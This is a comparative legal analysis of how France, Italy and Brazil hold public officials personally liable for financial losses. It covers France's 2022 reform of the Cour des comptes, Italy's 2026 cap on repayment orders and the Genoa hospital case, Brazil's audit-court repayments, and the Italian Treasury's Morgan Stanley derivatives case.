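France's Cour des comptes (the Cour) can punish the people responsible for a contract afterwards, but unlike the Italian and Brazilian audit bodies, it cannot stop the contract in advance. On 23 March 2022 the government issued an ordinance, a text with the force of law, that put public managers and public accountants under a single system of fines from 1 January 2023. Until then, France had treated the two professions very differently.

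### Accountants who repaid and managers who rarely answered

The accountants' liability was presumed and unconditional, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2025-1148 QPC du 18 juillet 2025* (2025), a note by France's constitutional court on one of its own rulings. If the Cour or a regional audit chamber found that an accountant had paid an irregular bill or failed to collect money owed to the public, the accountant had to make up the whole amount, careless or not. For example, an accountant who paid a town's genuine €50,000 bill without one of the required documents could owe €50,000, even if the town had received the goods and lost nothing. In 2006 Parliament excused accountants in cases of force majeure, and from 2011 judges could weigh the circumstances if the public body had suffered no loss.

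Managers answered to a separate court, the Cour de discipline budgétaire et financière (the managers' court), which dated from 1948. It could fine a manager up to a year's salary, or two years' for granting someone an unjustified advantage. Until 2014 it never gave more than four rulings in a year. Between 2013 and 2019 it gave 51 rulings, about seven a year for the whole French public sector, which covered 119 charges and imposed 78 fines. *La réforme de la responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics 3 ans après* (2025), a briefing for local officials by the consultancy RYDGE Conseil, calls managers' liability under this system "theoretical" and accountants' liability "systematic".

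Jean Bassères and Muriel Pacaud reviewed both systems for the government in 2020 and found that the managers' court imposed fines that bore very little relation to the sums at stake. The government complained that the accountants' system treated small and large errors alike, so accountants focused on protecting themselves instead of on the riskiest payments. Parliament authorised the reform in the budget law for 2022.

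### Who can be tried

The new system covers the staff of ministers' and mayors' private offices, every civil servant and soldier, and the directors and employees of any other body that the Cour or a regional chamber audits. That last group is wide. In 2025, for example, the Cour fined the chair of an animal charity for buying property without her board's approval, and the chair and treasurer of a staff welfare fund on the island of La Réunion for producing the fund's accounts late, according to the Cour des comptes' *Arrêts, avis et communications des juridictions financières* (2026).

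Ministers are exempt. So are mayors, the presidents of regions and departments, many of their deputies, and some unpaid volunteers. The argument for exempting politicians is that they already answer to voters or, for ministers, to Parliament. In 2016 the constitutional court accepted that politicians were in a different situation from officials.

Despite the exemption, anyone, including a minister, can face trial for handling public money without being a public accountant. Local politicians can also face trial if their authority fails to obey a court judgment, or if they commit an offence by ordering an accountant to make a payment that the accountant has refused. The Cour fined the former mayor of Ajaccio €10,000 over the city's failure to obey a judgment. A court had ruled against the city over an employee's dismissal from a secondment in 2006, and the city did not pay until 2023. *La responsabilité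 des gestionnaires publics* (2025), a summary of early rulings, puts the sum involved at €186,600.

An official can also escape liability by showing that they were following an order. If a superior gave it, the superior becomes liable instead, unless the order was plainly illegal and seriously harmful to the public interest. If it came in writing from an exempt politician, or from a vote of the local council, the official is not liable and the politician usually isn't either. Such an order has much the same effect as a British ministerial direction.

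### Ten offences

The Cour des comptes' *Rapport annuel sur le suivi des recommandations des juridictions financières* (2025) lists the offences and how often the prosecutor raised each of them when opening cases in 2024:

| Offence | Maximum fine | Times raised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules on revenue, spending or public property through a serious fault that causes a significant loss | 6 months' pay | 28 |
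| Causing a significant loss through serious mismanagement of a public enterprise | 6 months' pay | 2 |
| Obstructing a payment that the state has imposed on a public body | 6 months' pay | 2 |
| Giving oneself or someone else an unjustified advantage, out of personal interest | 6 months' pay | 25 |
| Failing to produce accounts | 1 month's pay | 11 |
| Committing spending without the required budget check | 1 month's pay | 2 |
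| Committing spending without the authority to do so | 1 month's pay | 17 |
| Causing a court to impose a penalty on the body for ignoring a judgment | 6 months' pay | 1 |
| Leaving a court-ordered sum unpaid | 6 months' pay | 3 |
| Handling public money without being a public accountant | 6 months' pay | 5 |

When the government proposed the reform, it said the new system would punish only faults with a significant financial impact and leave purely formal errors to an official's superiors. The three offences with a maximum fine of one month's pay don't fit that promise, since a manager can commit any of them without costing the public anything. They account for 30 of the 96 charges in the table.

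To prove the offence of granting an unjustified advantage, the prosecutor must show that the official had a personal interest, which judges have interpreted broadly. The mayor of Richwiller, a small town in Alsace, ordered his accountant to pay staff a year-end bonus that had no legal basis. The town had paid it for many years, and neither earlier accountants nor the state officials who check legality had objected. In December 2024 the Cour found that the mayor had a moral interest in paying the bonus because it avoided a dispute with his staff, and fined him €1,000. An appeal followed.

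### What counts as a serious fault and a significant loss

The prosecutor uses the first offence in the table most often. It requires a significant financial loss and a *faute grave* (serious fault), the French counterpart to gross negligence in Italian law. The ordinance does not define a serious fault, so judges have had to define it case by case.

The judges have held that a single mistake can be serious. The size of the financial consequences can also help to prove that a fault was serious, so the two conditions are less separate than the wording suggests. The judges also look at how important the broken rule is. Ignoring the rules on public contracts has counted as a serious fault, and so has missing the deadlines in an insurance policy.

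For the loss, the ordinance tells judges to compare it with the budget of the body or department for which the defendant was responsible. They count the full loss against each defendant and do not divide it among them. The Cour des comptes notes that its judges have avoided setting a threshold or ratio, but the cases that RYDGE Conseil summarises give an idea of the range:

| Case | Loss | Compared with | Share |
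|---|---|---|---|
| Sainte-Eulalie-en-Born, unclaimed insurance | €44,000 | Operating budget of €1.5 million | 2.9% |
| Metpark, uncollected parking income | €375,000 | Operating income of €19.4 million | 1.9% |
| Marana-Golo, unpaid water bills | €300,000 | Water revenue of €3.4 million | 8.8% |

A loss of about 2% of a body's income can therefore be significant. The figure the loss is compared with matters a great deal. When the Cour judged the sale of furniture from the château of Grignon, which involved officials from two public bodies, it compared the same loss with different figures depending on where each official worked.

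The loss must also be certain. In a case about a housing company in Marseille, the Cour accepted that a fall in an asset's value could count as spending, but dismissed the charge because nobody had established the fall beyond doubt. A manager whose fund still held shares that had lost half their value could presumably use the same defence until the fund sold them.

Some French lawyers first thought that the two conditions would make convictions rare. According to commentary cited by the Conseil constitutionnel, the judges have since interpreted the conditions more and more flexibly.

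### From referral to appeal

A case usually starts with an ordinary audit. If auditors in a regional chamber or in the Cour find a possible offence, their chamber refers it to the procureur général, the public prosecutor attached to the Cour. Prefects, ministry inspectors, tax directors and criminal prosecutors can also refer cases, as can a creditor that a public body has refused to pay despite a court judgment.

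Only the prosecutor can bring charges. The prosecutor may close the file, close it with a formal reminder of the law, or refer the case to the litigation chamber, the part of the Cour that judges managers. The president of that chamber then appoints a magistrate to investigate, who must look for evidence on both sides. When the magistrate has finished, the prosecutor has three months to send the case for trial, ask for more investigation or drop it. The chamber hears the case in public.

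A convicted manager can appeal to the Cour d'appel financière, which the reform created. The president of the Cour des comptes presides over it, and its other members are four people from the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), four from the Cour des comptes and two outside experts. The Conseil d'État can review the appeal court's rulings on points of law.

Two cases took 18 months or more to reach a ruling. The prosecutor applied to the chamber in September 2023 over an illegal bonus at Saint-Louis Agglomération, a group of towns in Alsace, and sent its president for trial in November 2024. The chamber ruled in March 2025, and the appeal ruling came in December. The regional chamber for Occitanie referred the other case in January 2024, and the judges ruled on it more than two years later, in the Cour des comptes' *Arrêt n° S-2026-0591* (2026).

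### An €800,000 fraud and two failed prosecutions

Staff of the department of Eure, in Normandy, paid nearly €800,000 to a swindler who had posed as the firm entitled to collect a supplier's invoices. In May 2024 the Cour found that a series of careless checks had let the payments through, and it fined the deputy finance director and the deputy paymaster €2,500 each. The appeal court upheld the ruling in February 2025.

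The two fines together came to about 0.6% of the loss. Before the reform, an accountant who had paid the wrong person could have owed the full sum, unless the minister forgave the debt. The deputy finance director would have had little reason at that time to worry about the managers' court.

Metpark, which runs car parks in the Bordeaux area, lost money because its managers were late in claiming what customers owed and did not supervise the staff who collected cash. The Cour fined the director €2,500 and the finance director €8,000. In Marana-Golo, in Corsica, it fined two accountants €5,000 and €4,000 for doing little about unpaid water bills, which they had considered too small to pursue. It also found the head of administration liable, but did not penalise him because he had no authority to sign the documents claiming the money.

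Some charges have failed because the judges did not find the required financial loss. Brittany's chamber of agriculture had given a contract, without inviting other bids, to an association with which it had close links. Because the facts dated from before 2023, the prosecutor had to satisfy the conditions of both the old law and the new one, including a financial loss. The Cour found no loss, so the charge failed. In June 2024, the judges found that managers at France Médias Monde, the state-owned international broadcaster, had committed serious faults, but not that these had caused a significant loss. They upheld only the charge of committing spending without authority, which carries a maximum fine of one month's pay.

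In April 2025, the appeal court reduced the fine imposed on the accountant of Péronne's municipal energy company. The first judges had blamed him partly because the board never saw the accounts, but the appeal court held that presenting them was the manager's job.

### The numbers since 2023

The litigation chamber gave 5 rulings under the new system in 2023 and 14 in 2024. In 2024 it imposed 26 fines of between €1,000 and €10,000, totalling €86,000, or about €3,300 each on average. The old managers' court averaged about 11 fines a year between 2013 and 2019. This comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the new system's fines also cover accountants, who used to come under a separate regime.

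The Chambre régionale des comptes Bretagne (2025), one of the regional audit chambers, counted 20 rulings in total by early February 2025. Among the 15 cases that RYDGE Conseil had collected by December 2025, the largest fine was €20,000. The director of Bordeaux's Crédit municipal, a public lending institution, received it for irregular loans that exposed the institution to serious credit risk and for paying some managers above the agreed limit. His deputy was fined €10,000. The Cour des comptes' *Arrêt n° S-2026-0200* (2026), delivered in March 2026, has the case number 50, which roughly indicates how many files have reached the judges.

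More cases are coming. The prosecutor received 68 referrals and opened 43 cases in 2023, received 77 and opened 48 in 2024, and received 105 and opened 50 in 2025. Referrals have grown much faster than cases opened, which suggests that the prosecutor has become more selective or that the office is short of staff.

Many files end without a trial. In 2024 the prosecutor closed 30 referrals, eight of them with a reminder of the law, and sent 23 warnings, mostly to bodies that had ignored a court judgment. The Cour des comptes reports that in the great majority of cases such a warning is enough to make the body pay its creditor. These warnings may be the most effective part of the system, since they get creditors their money without a fine. Trials are a small part of the work of the French audit courts, which also publish about 1,200 reports in an average year.

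### Punishment and its critics

The fine goes to the state's budget, even if the victim was a village. Sainte-Eulalie-en-Born lost €44,000 because its head of administration had not reported staff sick leave to the insurer in time, and she was fined €1,000. The ordinance ties the amount to the gravity of the fault, any repetition and the loss caused, but the manager's pay sets the ceiling. A person who earns €60,000 a year cannot be fined more than €30,000 for the most serious offences, however large the loss. The total fine for several offences cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious one, except that a fine for handling public money without being an accountant can be added. The Cour also publishes its rulings in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, and this may hurt a senior official more than the fine.

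In 2024 the Cour spent about €5.7 million on staff for its liability work, including cases left over from the old system, and imposed €86,000 in fines. The reform halved the old maximum fine and abolished the minimum fines, although Bassères and Pacaud had criticised the old fines for being out of proportion to the losses. The defence is that the fines were never meant to raise money or to repay anyone. The state's aim is to protect "financial public order", meaning the rules that safeguard public money, and it can do that by punishing a few bad cases. The number of rulings does not show whether a €3,300 fine is enough to deter anybody.

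The exemption of elected politicians is harder to defend. In a small town the mayor often makes the decisions that cost the most, and the Cour can punish a mayor only under the exceptions. The main reply is that mayors can still be prosecuted in the criminal courts. Regional chambers sent 61 files to criminal prosecutors in 2024, and the Cour des comptes believes that so many of these files concern local authorities partly because its own judges can punish local politicians only in limited cases. But the criminal route is slow and uncertain. Of all the files that the audit courts have sent since 2004, 13% have led to a conviction, prosecutors have dropped 27%, and 55% are still open. Nor does it cover most mayors who were careless but honest, because they have usually committed no crime.

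Managers complain that they have too much to fear. In May 2025 the senator Mathieu Darnaud told the government that the new system did not define serious fault clearly and exposed officials to conviction even if they had meant no harm and gained nothing. He said this was causing "a form of inhibition" in public administration. He is partly right about the definition, since the judges have deliberately left both conditions open. But 26 fines in a year is very few for a country with several million public employees, and judges have made allowances, as they did for the head of administration in Marana-Golo. In the animal charity's case they counted it in the defendants' favour that the board had known about the spending and raised no alarm.

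Legal costs are a more concrete grievance. French officials who face criminal charges over their work can usually have their employer pay for a lawyer. In January 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled that officials have no such right before the Cour, because its fines are not criminal penalties. Even a manager who is acquitted may therefore spend more on a lawyer than the fine would have cost. In her reply to Darnaud, the minister for public accounts conceded that the ruling had raised questions among officials and said that a law could extend the protection to cases before the Cour, except where the fault was unrelated to the official's duties.

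On 18 July 2025, the constitutional court struck down the maximum fine for managers without a salary, such as the elected president of a chamber of agriculture. Two former presidents of the chamber in Loir-et-Cher had challenged the maximum, which was fixed and based on the pay of a top civil servant. The court found that it had no connection with what such a person could afford. The ruling took effect immediately, and Parliament amended the article that set the maximum in the budget law of 19 February 2026.

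## Making officials repay in Italy and Brazil

Audit judges in Italy and Brazil can order an official to repay a loss to the body that suffered it, whereas French fines go to the state. Lawyers call this compensatory liability. The judges base the order on the size of the loss, so an official can owe many times the maximum French fine. Italy recently put a low ceiling on these orders for careless officials. Brazil has no ceiling, and its judges can add a fine as large as the loss.

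### What an Italian prosecutor must prove

The Corte has its own prosecutors, who work in regional offices. IMG Press' *Scudo erariale e riforma della Corte dei Conti* (2026) sets out five things a prosecutor must prove to win a case. The defendant must have a public role, as an employee, a manager or an elected politician. The defendant must have broken the rules of that role, through something they did or failed to do. A public body, not necessarily the defendant's employer, must have suffered a loss. The breach must have caused the loss. And the defendant must have acted with intent or gross negligence.

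Italian politicians lack the general exemption that French mayors have, but they have a strong defence. A mayor who approves a decision that belongs to the technical staff is not liable if he acted in good faith. Since January 2026, if a responsible official proposed or signed the decision and nobody gave a formal opinion against it, judges must presume good faith unless the prosecutor proves otherwise.

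Few complaints lead to a trial. In *Cerimonia di inaugurazione dell'anno giudiziario 2026*, his speech as the Corte's prosecutor general, Silvestri (2026) reported that the regional offices received 48,505 reports of losses in 2025. They closed 20,184 at first reading, opened 25,295 investigations, sent 1,132 suspects a pre-trial invitation to respond, and issued 979 summonses. Roughly two cases go to trial for every hundred reports, though some of the summonses must concern reports from earlier years.

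Even when the prosecutor proves everything, a 1934 decree lets the judges charge the official with only part of the loss. According to *La (ennesima) riforma della Corte dei conti* (Caso, 2026), they have reduced repayment orders because of a defendant's income, health or service record, because an office had followed an unlawful practice for years, or because people who were not on trial shared the blame. They must also subtract any benefit that the administration or the community gained from the conduct. If a town paid €100,000 for unauthorised repairs that were worth €80,000 to it, the loss would be about €20,000.

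### Narrower liability since 1996

In 1996 Italy's Parliament limited officials' liability to intent and gross negligence, which freed them from claims over slight carelessness. The Constitutional Court accepted the change in 1998, reasoning that Parliament could protect officials from a fear of liability that would slow the administration down. Italians call this fear *paura della firma* (fear of signing). It leads officials to avoid or delay lawful decisions because they might have to pay for them.

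Parliament did not define gross negligence, so the judges had to. Caso describes three approaches. At first they looked for extreme carelessness about a foreseeable loss, much as a criminal court would. Later they asked whether the official had broken duties that even an average person would understand. More recently they have identified the rule meant to prevent the loss and asked how far the official could be expected to follow it in the conditions of the time.

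In July 2020, during the pandemic, Italy's government suspended liability for gross negligence, but only for acts, not omissions. Officials were no longer liable for carelessly signing a bad contract, but could still owe the loss if they carelessly failed to sign a good one. The government wanted to get building projects moving, and this rule made signing the safer choice. The suspension was due to end on 31 July 2021, but repeated extensions kept it in force until 31 December 2025. It depends on the date of the act, so it still protects an official who carelessly signed a bad contract in 2023.

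The Constitutional Court upheld the suspension in Judgment 132 of 2024 because it was temporary. It also listed permanent reforms that Parliament could consider, including a clearer definition of gross negligence, a ceiling on repayment and wider use of insurance. Parliament adopted versions of all three in the law of January 2026, which also protects officials when the Corte misses its deadline for prior review.

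### The 2026 definition and the double cap

Under *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1*, gross negligence consists of any of the following:

- a manifest breach of the applicable rules of law
- a misreading of the facts
- asserting a fact that the official file indisputably rules out, or denying one that it indisputably establishes.

Judges decide whether a breach was manifest by considering how clear and precise the rule was, and how serious and inexcusable the breach was. An official who relied on the prevailing case law or on the opinion of a competent authority is not grossly negligent.

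Caso notes that Parliament borrowed this wording from a 1988 law on the liability of judges, who decide cases from a file. He doubts that it suits people who do physical work. He gives the example of a museum attendant who ignores a smoking ban and sets fire to a curtain. In his view, this conduct fits none of the listed cases, so the prosecutor could not claim for the damaged works of art. The 2023 procurement code defines the same concept more broadly, including failures of prudence, skill and diligence and the omission of normal checks, so Parliament has given it two different definitions within three years.

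The reform mainly limits how much officials must repay. Unless the official acted with intent or unlawfully enriched himself, the judges must now limit the order to 30% of the loss or twice his gross annual pay, whichever is lower. They use his pay from the year in which the conduct began, or from the year before or after it. If he receives a fee or an allowance instead of a salary, the second limit is twice that sum.

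For an official who earns €60,000 a year, the limits work out as follows:

| Loss | 30% of the loss | Twice annual pay | Most the official can owe | Least the public bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €15,000 | €120,000 | €15,000 | €35,000 |
| €400,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 | €280,000 |
| €2 million | €600,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 | €1.88 million |
| €20 million | €6 million | €120,000 | €120,000 | €19.88 million |

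Once the loss exceeds about 6.7 times the official's annual pay, the limit based on pay applies and the official's debt stops growing. A manager who carelessly loses €20 million therefore owes no more than one who loses €400,000.

Anyone who takes a post managing public money must now buy insurance against losses caused by gross negligence before starting work. The insurer must also be a party to any trial over such a loss. This should make the money easier to collect, since an insurer can pay at once, but an insured official may lose little beyond the premium.

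In the most serious cases, the judges can also suspend a convicted official from managing public money for between six months and three years. The employer must move the official to study and research duties and begin a procedure that can affect the official's career. But if the official voluntarily pays everything the judgment requires, the judgment's other effects end. A wealthy or well-insured manager can therefore end the suspension early by paying.

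The same law introduces a fine for delay. An official responsible for a procedure under the recovery plan who makes it overrun by more than 10% can owe between €150 and two years' gross pay. Two years' gross pay is also the maximum an official can owe for losing €20 million through gross negligence.

### The Genoa hospital case

In 2014 a doctor at a public hospital in Sestri Ponente, a district of Genoa, performed a lumbar puncture on a patient taking anticoagulant drugs, which were a clear reason not to do it. The patient suffered a spinal cord injury that left him paraplegic. According to the Corte dei conti's *Ordinanza 9/2026* (2026), the local health authority paid €1.25 million to the patient and €50,000 to each of his two lawyers, a total public loss of €1.35 million.

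The prosecutor claimed the money from three doctors. One settled under a fast-track procedure and paid €90,000. In November 2024 the Corte's judges for Liguria ordered the second to pay €945,000 and the third €135,000, plus interest and an adjustment for inflation.

The doctor who owed €945,000 appealed. He argued that the puncture had not caused the injury, because scans had shown no bleeding in the spinal canal and the injury was at least 30 centimetres from the puncture. He also argued that the patient's condition had been obscure and complex, so any mistake was not grossly negligent. After the 2026 law came into force, he asked the judges to limit his debt to twice his gross pay for 2014, or €170,000, because the law's rules apply to every case without a final judgment.

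The prosecutor replied that medical guidelines count as rules of law for a doctor, and that this doctor had also misread the facts when he assumed the puncture was safe. In April 2026 the appeal judges rejected the doctor's arguments on liability and left only the amount to be decided. They read the new definition more broadly than Caso does, and on their reading his museum attendant might well be liable.

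The first judges ordered one doctor to pay €945,000, which was 70% of the €1.35 million loss. If the new law had applied to all three doctors from the start, they could together have owed no more than 30% of the loss, or €405,000, and the health authority would have had to bear at least €945,000. The two €945,000 figures match by coincidence. If the doctor's appeal succeeds, his debt will fall to €170,000.

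### The challenge to the cap

On 23 April 2026 the appeal judges postponed deciding the amount and asked the Constitutional Court whether the cap was lawful. According to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Danno erariale, la Corte dei conti impugna la legge Foti alla Consulta* (2026), they called the system "manifestly irrational". The law already requires judges to reduce an order if the damaged body contributed to its own loss. The cap then leaves that body to bear at least 70% of the remaining loss, even if it did nothing wrong. The judges added that taxpayers suffer twice, first losing the service their money should have bought and then paying for the mismanagement.

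The appeal judges also argued that a manager who knows he can owe only a fraction of a possible loss has less reason to be careful, according to Open's *La riforma della Corte dei conti finisce alla Consulta*. Donato Centrone, who chairs the association of the Corte's magistrates, objected most strongly to the law's effect on cases already under way.

The best argument for a cap is that officials may be unable to repay very large orders, as the Genoa case also shows. The doctor's gross pay was about €85,000 a year, so the original order of €945,000 came to eleven years' pay. Italian creditors can usually seize no more than a fifth of a salary, so he would need more than fifty years to pay it from his salary. Unless he had savings, property or insurance, the health authority was unlikely to recover most of the money. The Constitutional Court itself suggested a ceiling in 2024, so it is unlikely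 to reject a cap altogether. It could more easily object to the level of the cap or to the rule that covers pending cases.

Caso accepts that Parliament may decide how much of a loss the public should bear, so he objects less to the 30% limit than to the one based on pay. An official's salary has nothing to do with the size of a loss. If judges set the debt by salary, he argues, compensation starts to look like punishment, and a defendant who has also faced a criminal trial could complain of being punished twice for the same conduct.

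No ruling from the Constitutional Court had appeared by early December 2026. According to La Notizia's *Corte dei Conti, la riforma delle destre finisce alla Consulta* (2026), the Corte dei Conti's judges in Puglia have sent the Constitutional Court a separate question about the new definition of gross negligence, which they fear is too narrow.

Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, first addressed the reform in August, in the case of a municipal company's chairman who had failed to collect local taxes and wanted the cap applied to him. NT+ Diritto's *Danno erariale, primo chiarimento delle Sezioni Unite sulla “legge Foti* (2026) reported that the court declined to decide whether the cap applied, because it can review the Corte's rulings only on questions of jurisdiction. But the court said that the new definition specifies what gross negligence means and does not add a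 further limit on liability. This gives little support to defendants who hoped the reform would defeat most claims.

The cap may also send more cases to the ordinary courts. A public body can sue its own employee there, and Caso explains that the employee is then worse off, because slight negligence is enough, there is no cap, each defendant can owe the whole sum, and the debt passes to the heirs. Until now public bodies have mostly sued employees after a citizen sued the body first. In September 2026 the Court of Cassation confirmed that both routes remain open, according to NT+ Diritto's *Danni alla Pa, più spazio alla responsabilità civile* (2026). The Genoa health authority could have a stronger reason to use the civil route if the cap survives. But the managers of a public body may be reluctant to sue a colleague, which is partly why the Corte has prosecutors.

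The cap does not cover every payment the Corte can impose. In the Corte dei conti's *Sentenza 30 settembre 2026, n. 159* (2026), appeal judges held that the 2026 law does not apply to the fines for politicians who cause a municipality's insolvency. In that case, the lower court had fined two people €24,000 and about €4,766 over the insolvency of Pizzone, a small municipality in Molise. Such politicians also face a ten-year ban, and one of the two challenged its fixed length as disproportionate.

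### Judged accounts in Brazil

In Brazil a case begins with an account, much as it did in Napoleon's France. The 1988 Constitution gives the Tribunal the power to judge the accounts of everyone who manages federal money or causes a loss of it. The Tribunal can judge ministers, but it only gives an opinion on the president's yearly accounts, which Congress judges.

The Tribunal can find accounts regular, regular with reservations, or irregular. Accounts are irregular if, for example, the manager never submitted them, broke the law, managed the money uneconomically or stole it.

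Most repayment orders come from a procedure called a special rendering of accounts. Suppose the health ministry gives a town R$1 million to build a clinic, and the mayor can show invoices for only R$600,000. The ministry must ask for the missing R$400,000. If it gets no satisfactory answer, it establishes the facts, calculates the loss, names the people responsible and sends the file to the Tribunal, which hears their defence and decides the case.

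Anyone who spends federal money in Brazil bears the burden of proving that they spent it properly. A mayor who has no papers loses, even if nobody can show where the money went, whereas an Italian prosecutor would have to prove the loss and the mayor's part in it. The Brazilian rule makes cases much easier to win, but it can ruin an honest mayor whose successor has lost the files.

If the Tribunal finds a loss, it orders repayment of the full amount with inflation and interest. Several people, including a company that profited, can each owe the whole sum. The Tribunal's organic law of 1992 lets it add a fine of up to 100% of the updated loss. In the example, the mayor could owe R$400,000 to the federal government and as much again in fines, before interest. When there is no loss, the Tribunal can still fine a manager for a serious breach of the rules, up to a ceiling that it adjusts every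 year.

The Tribunal can also, by an absolute majority, bar a person from senior appointed posts in the federal government for five to eight years. In October 2016 it barred Guido Mantega, a former finance minister, for five years and Arno Augustin, a former head of the treasury, for eight. Under them the treasury had delayed payments to state-owned banks, which had to cover social benefits out of their own funds. The Tribunal also fined both men, but the fines were small compared with the sums involved, and the bans were the heavier penalty. A separate electoral law can keep a person from standing for office for eight years if the Tribunal has rejected their accounts over intentional misconduct.

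### The "gross error" test of 2018

Brazil changed its fault rule at about the time Italy was debating the fear of signing. Law 13,655 of 2018 limited public officials' personal liability for their decisions and technical opinions to cases of intent or "gross error". A decree of 2019 defined gross error as a manifest, evident and inexcusable error committed with gross negligence. Under the decree, a large loss does not by itself prove gross error, whereas in France a large loss can help prove a serious fault.

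The Tribunal soon held that an error is gross if even a person of less than normal diligence would have noticed it. It applied this test to fines and bans but not to repayment orders. It reasoned that the Constitution lets the state recover losses from officials who acted with intent or fault, without requiring any particular degree of fault, so Congress could not raise the standard through an ordinary law. A slightly careless official may therefore escape a fine and still owe the entire loss.

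Critics of this reading say that it defeats the purpose of the 2018 law, because an official worried about signing will fear a limited fine less than a debt of millions. The Supreme Court strengthened their case in March 2024 by holding that Congress may decide what degree of fault the Constitution requires, as long as public money remains adequately protected. The ruling removes much of the basis for the Tribunal's distinction but does not itself cancel any repayment order.

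### Sums ordered and sums collected

In Italy the body that suffered the loss must enforce the judgment, and the prosecutor monitors its progress. Silvestri put the money recovered in 2025 at €88.2 million, including €75.7 million from judgments, €9.3 million from payments before a summons and €3.1 million from special procedures such as the one the Genoa doctor used. The total is about a thousand times what the French Cour imposed in fines in 2024, although repayments and fines serve different purposes.

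Silvestri gave a total of €642.6 million recovered from 2021 to 2025, in answer to critics who call the system ineffective. He did not compare it with the sums judges had ordered, so it does not show what share the state collects. The official totals are also inconsistent. BlogSicilia's *Dal 2020 recuperati dalla Corte dei conti oltre 407 milioni* (2025) gave the Corte's figure from a year earlier, just over €407 million for 2020 to 2024, but Silvestri's figures imply about €554 million for 2021 to 2024 alone. The two totals must count different things, and his figure for 2025, which he broke down by source, is safer to rely on.

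He expects the cap to reduce recoveries sharply. But the cap does not affect cases of fraud and other intentional conduct, so if most of the money comes from those cases, recoveries will fall less than he fears.

Brazil's Tribunal usually orders several billion reais a year in repayments and fines. Its rulings are directly enforceable, so the government's lawyers can ask a court to seize assets without proving the debt again. The debtor normally has fifteen days to pay. The Tribunal can then order deductions from a public salary, or send the file to the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in court. The Tribunal cannot seize assets itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that only the public body owed the money can enforce such a ruling.

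The government collects only a small part of these sums, probably a few per cent in an ordinary year. Many debtors are closed charities or former mayors of poor towns, with nothing left to seize. Others ask the courts to annul the ruling, which can take years. Repayment claims based on the Tribunal's rulings can also expire, normally after five years, under a 2020 Supreme Court decision.

The largest recoveries come from companies that still have assets. In the 1990s contractors and a judge diverted about R$169 million from the construction of a labour court in São Paulo. In 2001 the Tribunal ordered repayment from debtors including Grupo OK, a company owned by the former senator Luiz Estevão. In 2012 the company agreed to pay about R$468 million, R$80 million at once and the rest in monthly instalments over eight years.

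## Judging financial decisions that went wrong

Public money can be lost without carelessness or dishonesty. If a public fund buys shares and the market falls by a fifth, the manager may still have made a reasonable choice. Treating every loss as a fault would frighten managers away from any risk, but judges still need to be able to hold reckless managers liable, so they cannot defer to every expert.

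Most audit courts try to review only whether officials had the legal power to make a financial decision and took the required steps, and avoid judging whether the decision was wise. British auditors criticised the Royal Mail sale as unwise, but a court that can impose a debt of millions has more reason to be careful about making such judgments.

### The Italian Treasury's derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or an exchange rate. Governments use derivatives mainly to manage the cost of their debt. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum, usually with one paying a fixed rate and the other a variable rate. A swaption is an option to enter a swap at a later date.

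According to the Corte dei conti's *Sent. n.346/2018* (2018), the Italian Treasury sold the investment bank Morgan Stanley a swaption on €2 billion in July 2004 and raised the amount to €3 billion a month later. The Treasury received about €47 million for the option. Morgan Stanley exercised it in August 2005, which started a thirty-year swap. Each year the Treasury had to pay 4.9% of €3 billion, or €147 million, and received interest on the same amount at Euribor, a variable rate at which banks lend to each other in euros. If Euribor were 1.5%, the Treasury would receive €45 million and lose €102 million that year, more than twice what it had earned from the option.

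A framework agreement from the mid-1990s governed all the Treasury's derivatives with Morgan Stanley. One clause let the bank, but not the Treasury, close every contract if the bank's exposure to Italy rose above a limit that depended on Italy's credit rating. In late 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the bank prepared to use the clause. The two sides then had 19 contracts, four of which were worth more than €2 billion to the bank.

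The Treasury could move the contracts to another bank, provide collateral or pay to close them. It failed to find another bank. After about a month of talks, it closed the four contracts and renegotiated two others, at a total cost of €3.11 billion, including about €86 million in execution costs.

In June 2017 the Corte's regional prosecutor claimed €3.94 billion from Morgan Stanley, from Maria Cannata, who had managed the public debt, and from three former heads of the Treasury: Vincenzo La Via, Domenico Siniscalco and Vittorio Grilli. The claim also covered how the officials had handled the contracts in earlier years, which is presumably why it was larger than the final payment.

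The prosecutor argued that selling swaptions was speculation. If interest rates rose, Morgan Stanley would let its option lapse, and the Treasury would keep the fee but have no protection against more expensive borrowing. If rates fell, the bank would use the option, and the Treasury would have to pay more than the market rate for decades. The Treasury could gain no more than the fee, but its loss had no fixed limit. The Treasury's declared aim was to protect itself against rising rates, so in the prosecutor's view the officials had used public money for a purpose the law did not allow.

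The prosecutor also accused the officials of mismanaging the closing clause. The bank's exposure had allegedly been above the limit since at least 2000, so the bank could have demanded its money at any time for more than a decade. The two sides had planned an agreement on collateral but never signed it.

The claim against Morgan Stanley rested on its role as a "specialist", one of the banks that trade Italian government bonds and help the Treasury manage its debt. The prosecutor argued that this role gave the bank duties like those of an official. This mattered in practice because only Morgan Stanley could have paid a sum of this size.

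### Why the Italian courts refused to judge the choice

In June 2018 the Corte's judges for Lazio ruled that they had no jurisdiction over the claim, and the appeal judges agreed in March 2019. Caldarelli (2021), in *Sui confini esterni della giurisdizione contabile*, explains their reasons. The appeal judges compared the Treasury with local councils. The law had allowed councils to use derivatives only for limited purposes, and later banned their use, but no law restricted the state in this way. The judges concluded that examining individual contracts would mean reviewing economic policy, which belongs to the government.

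They also found that Morgan Stanley had no public role. The Treasury had made its own decisions after its own technical assessment, and the bank's duty to inform its client did not make it part of the administration. *Contratti derivati e responsabilità erariale* (Danusso and Frustaci, 2022) similarly describes the prosecutor's theory as an assumption that the bank had steered the Treasury's choices. Danusso had been one of the bank's lawyers in the case.

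The judges in the Italian Treasury derivatives case never decided whether anyone had been careless, so FIRSTonline's *Derivati, Corte Conti assolve ex ministri e vertici del Tesoro* is misleading when it calls the outcome an acquittal. In the reasoning the site quotes, the judges accepted that they could check whether a decision was compatible with the body's public purposes. If it was, they could not examine how the official had carried it out.

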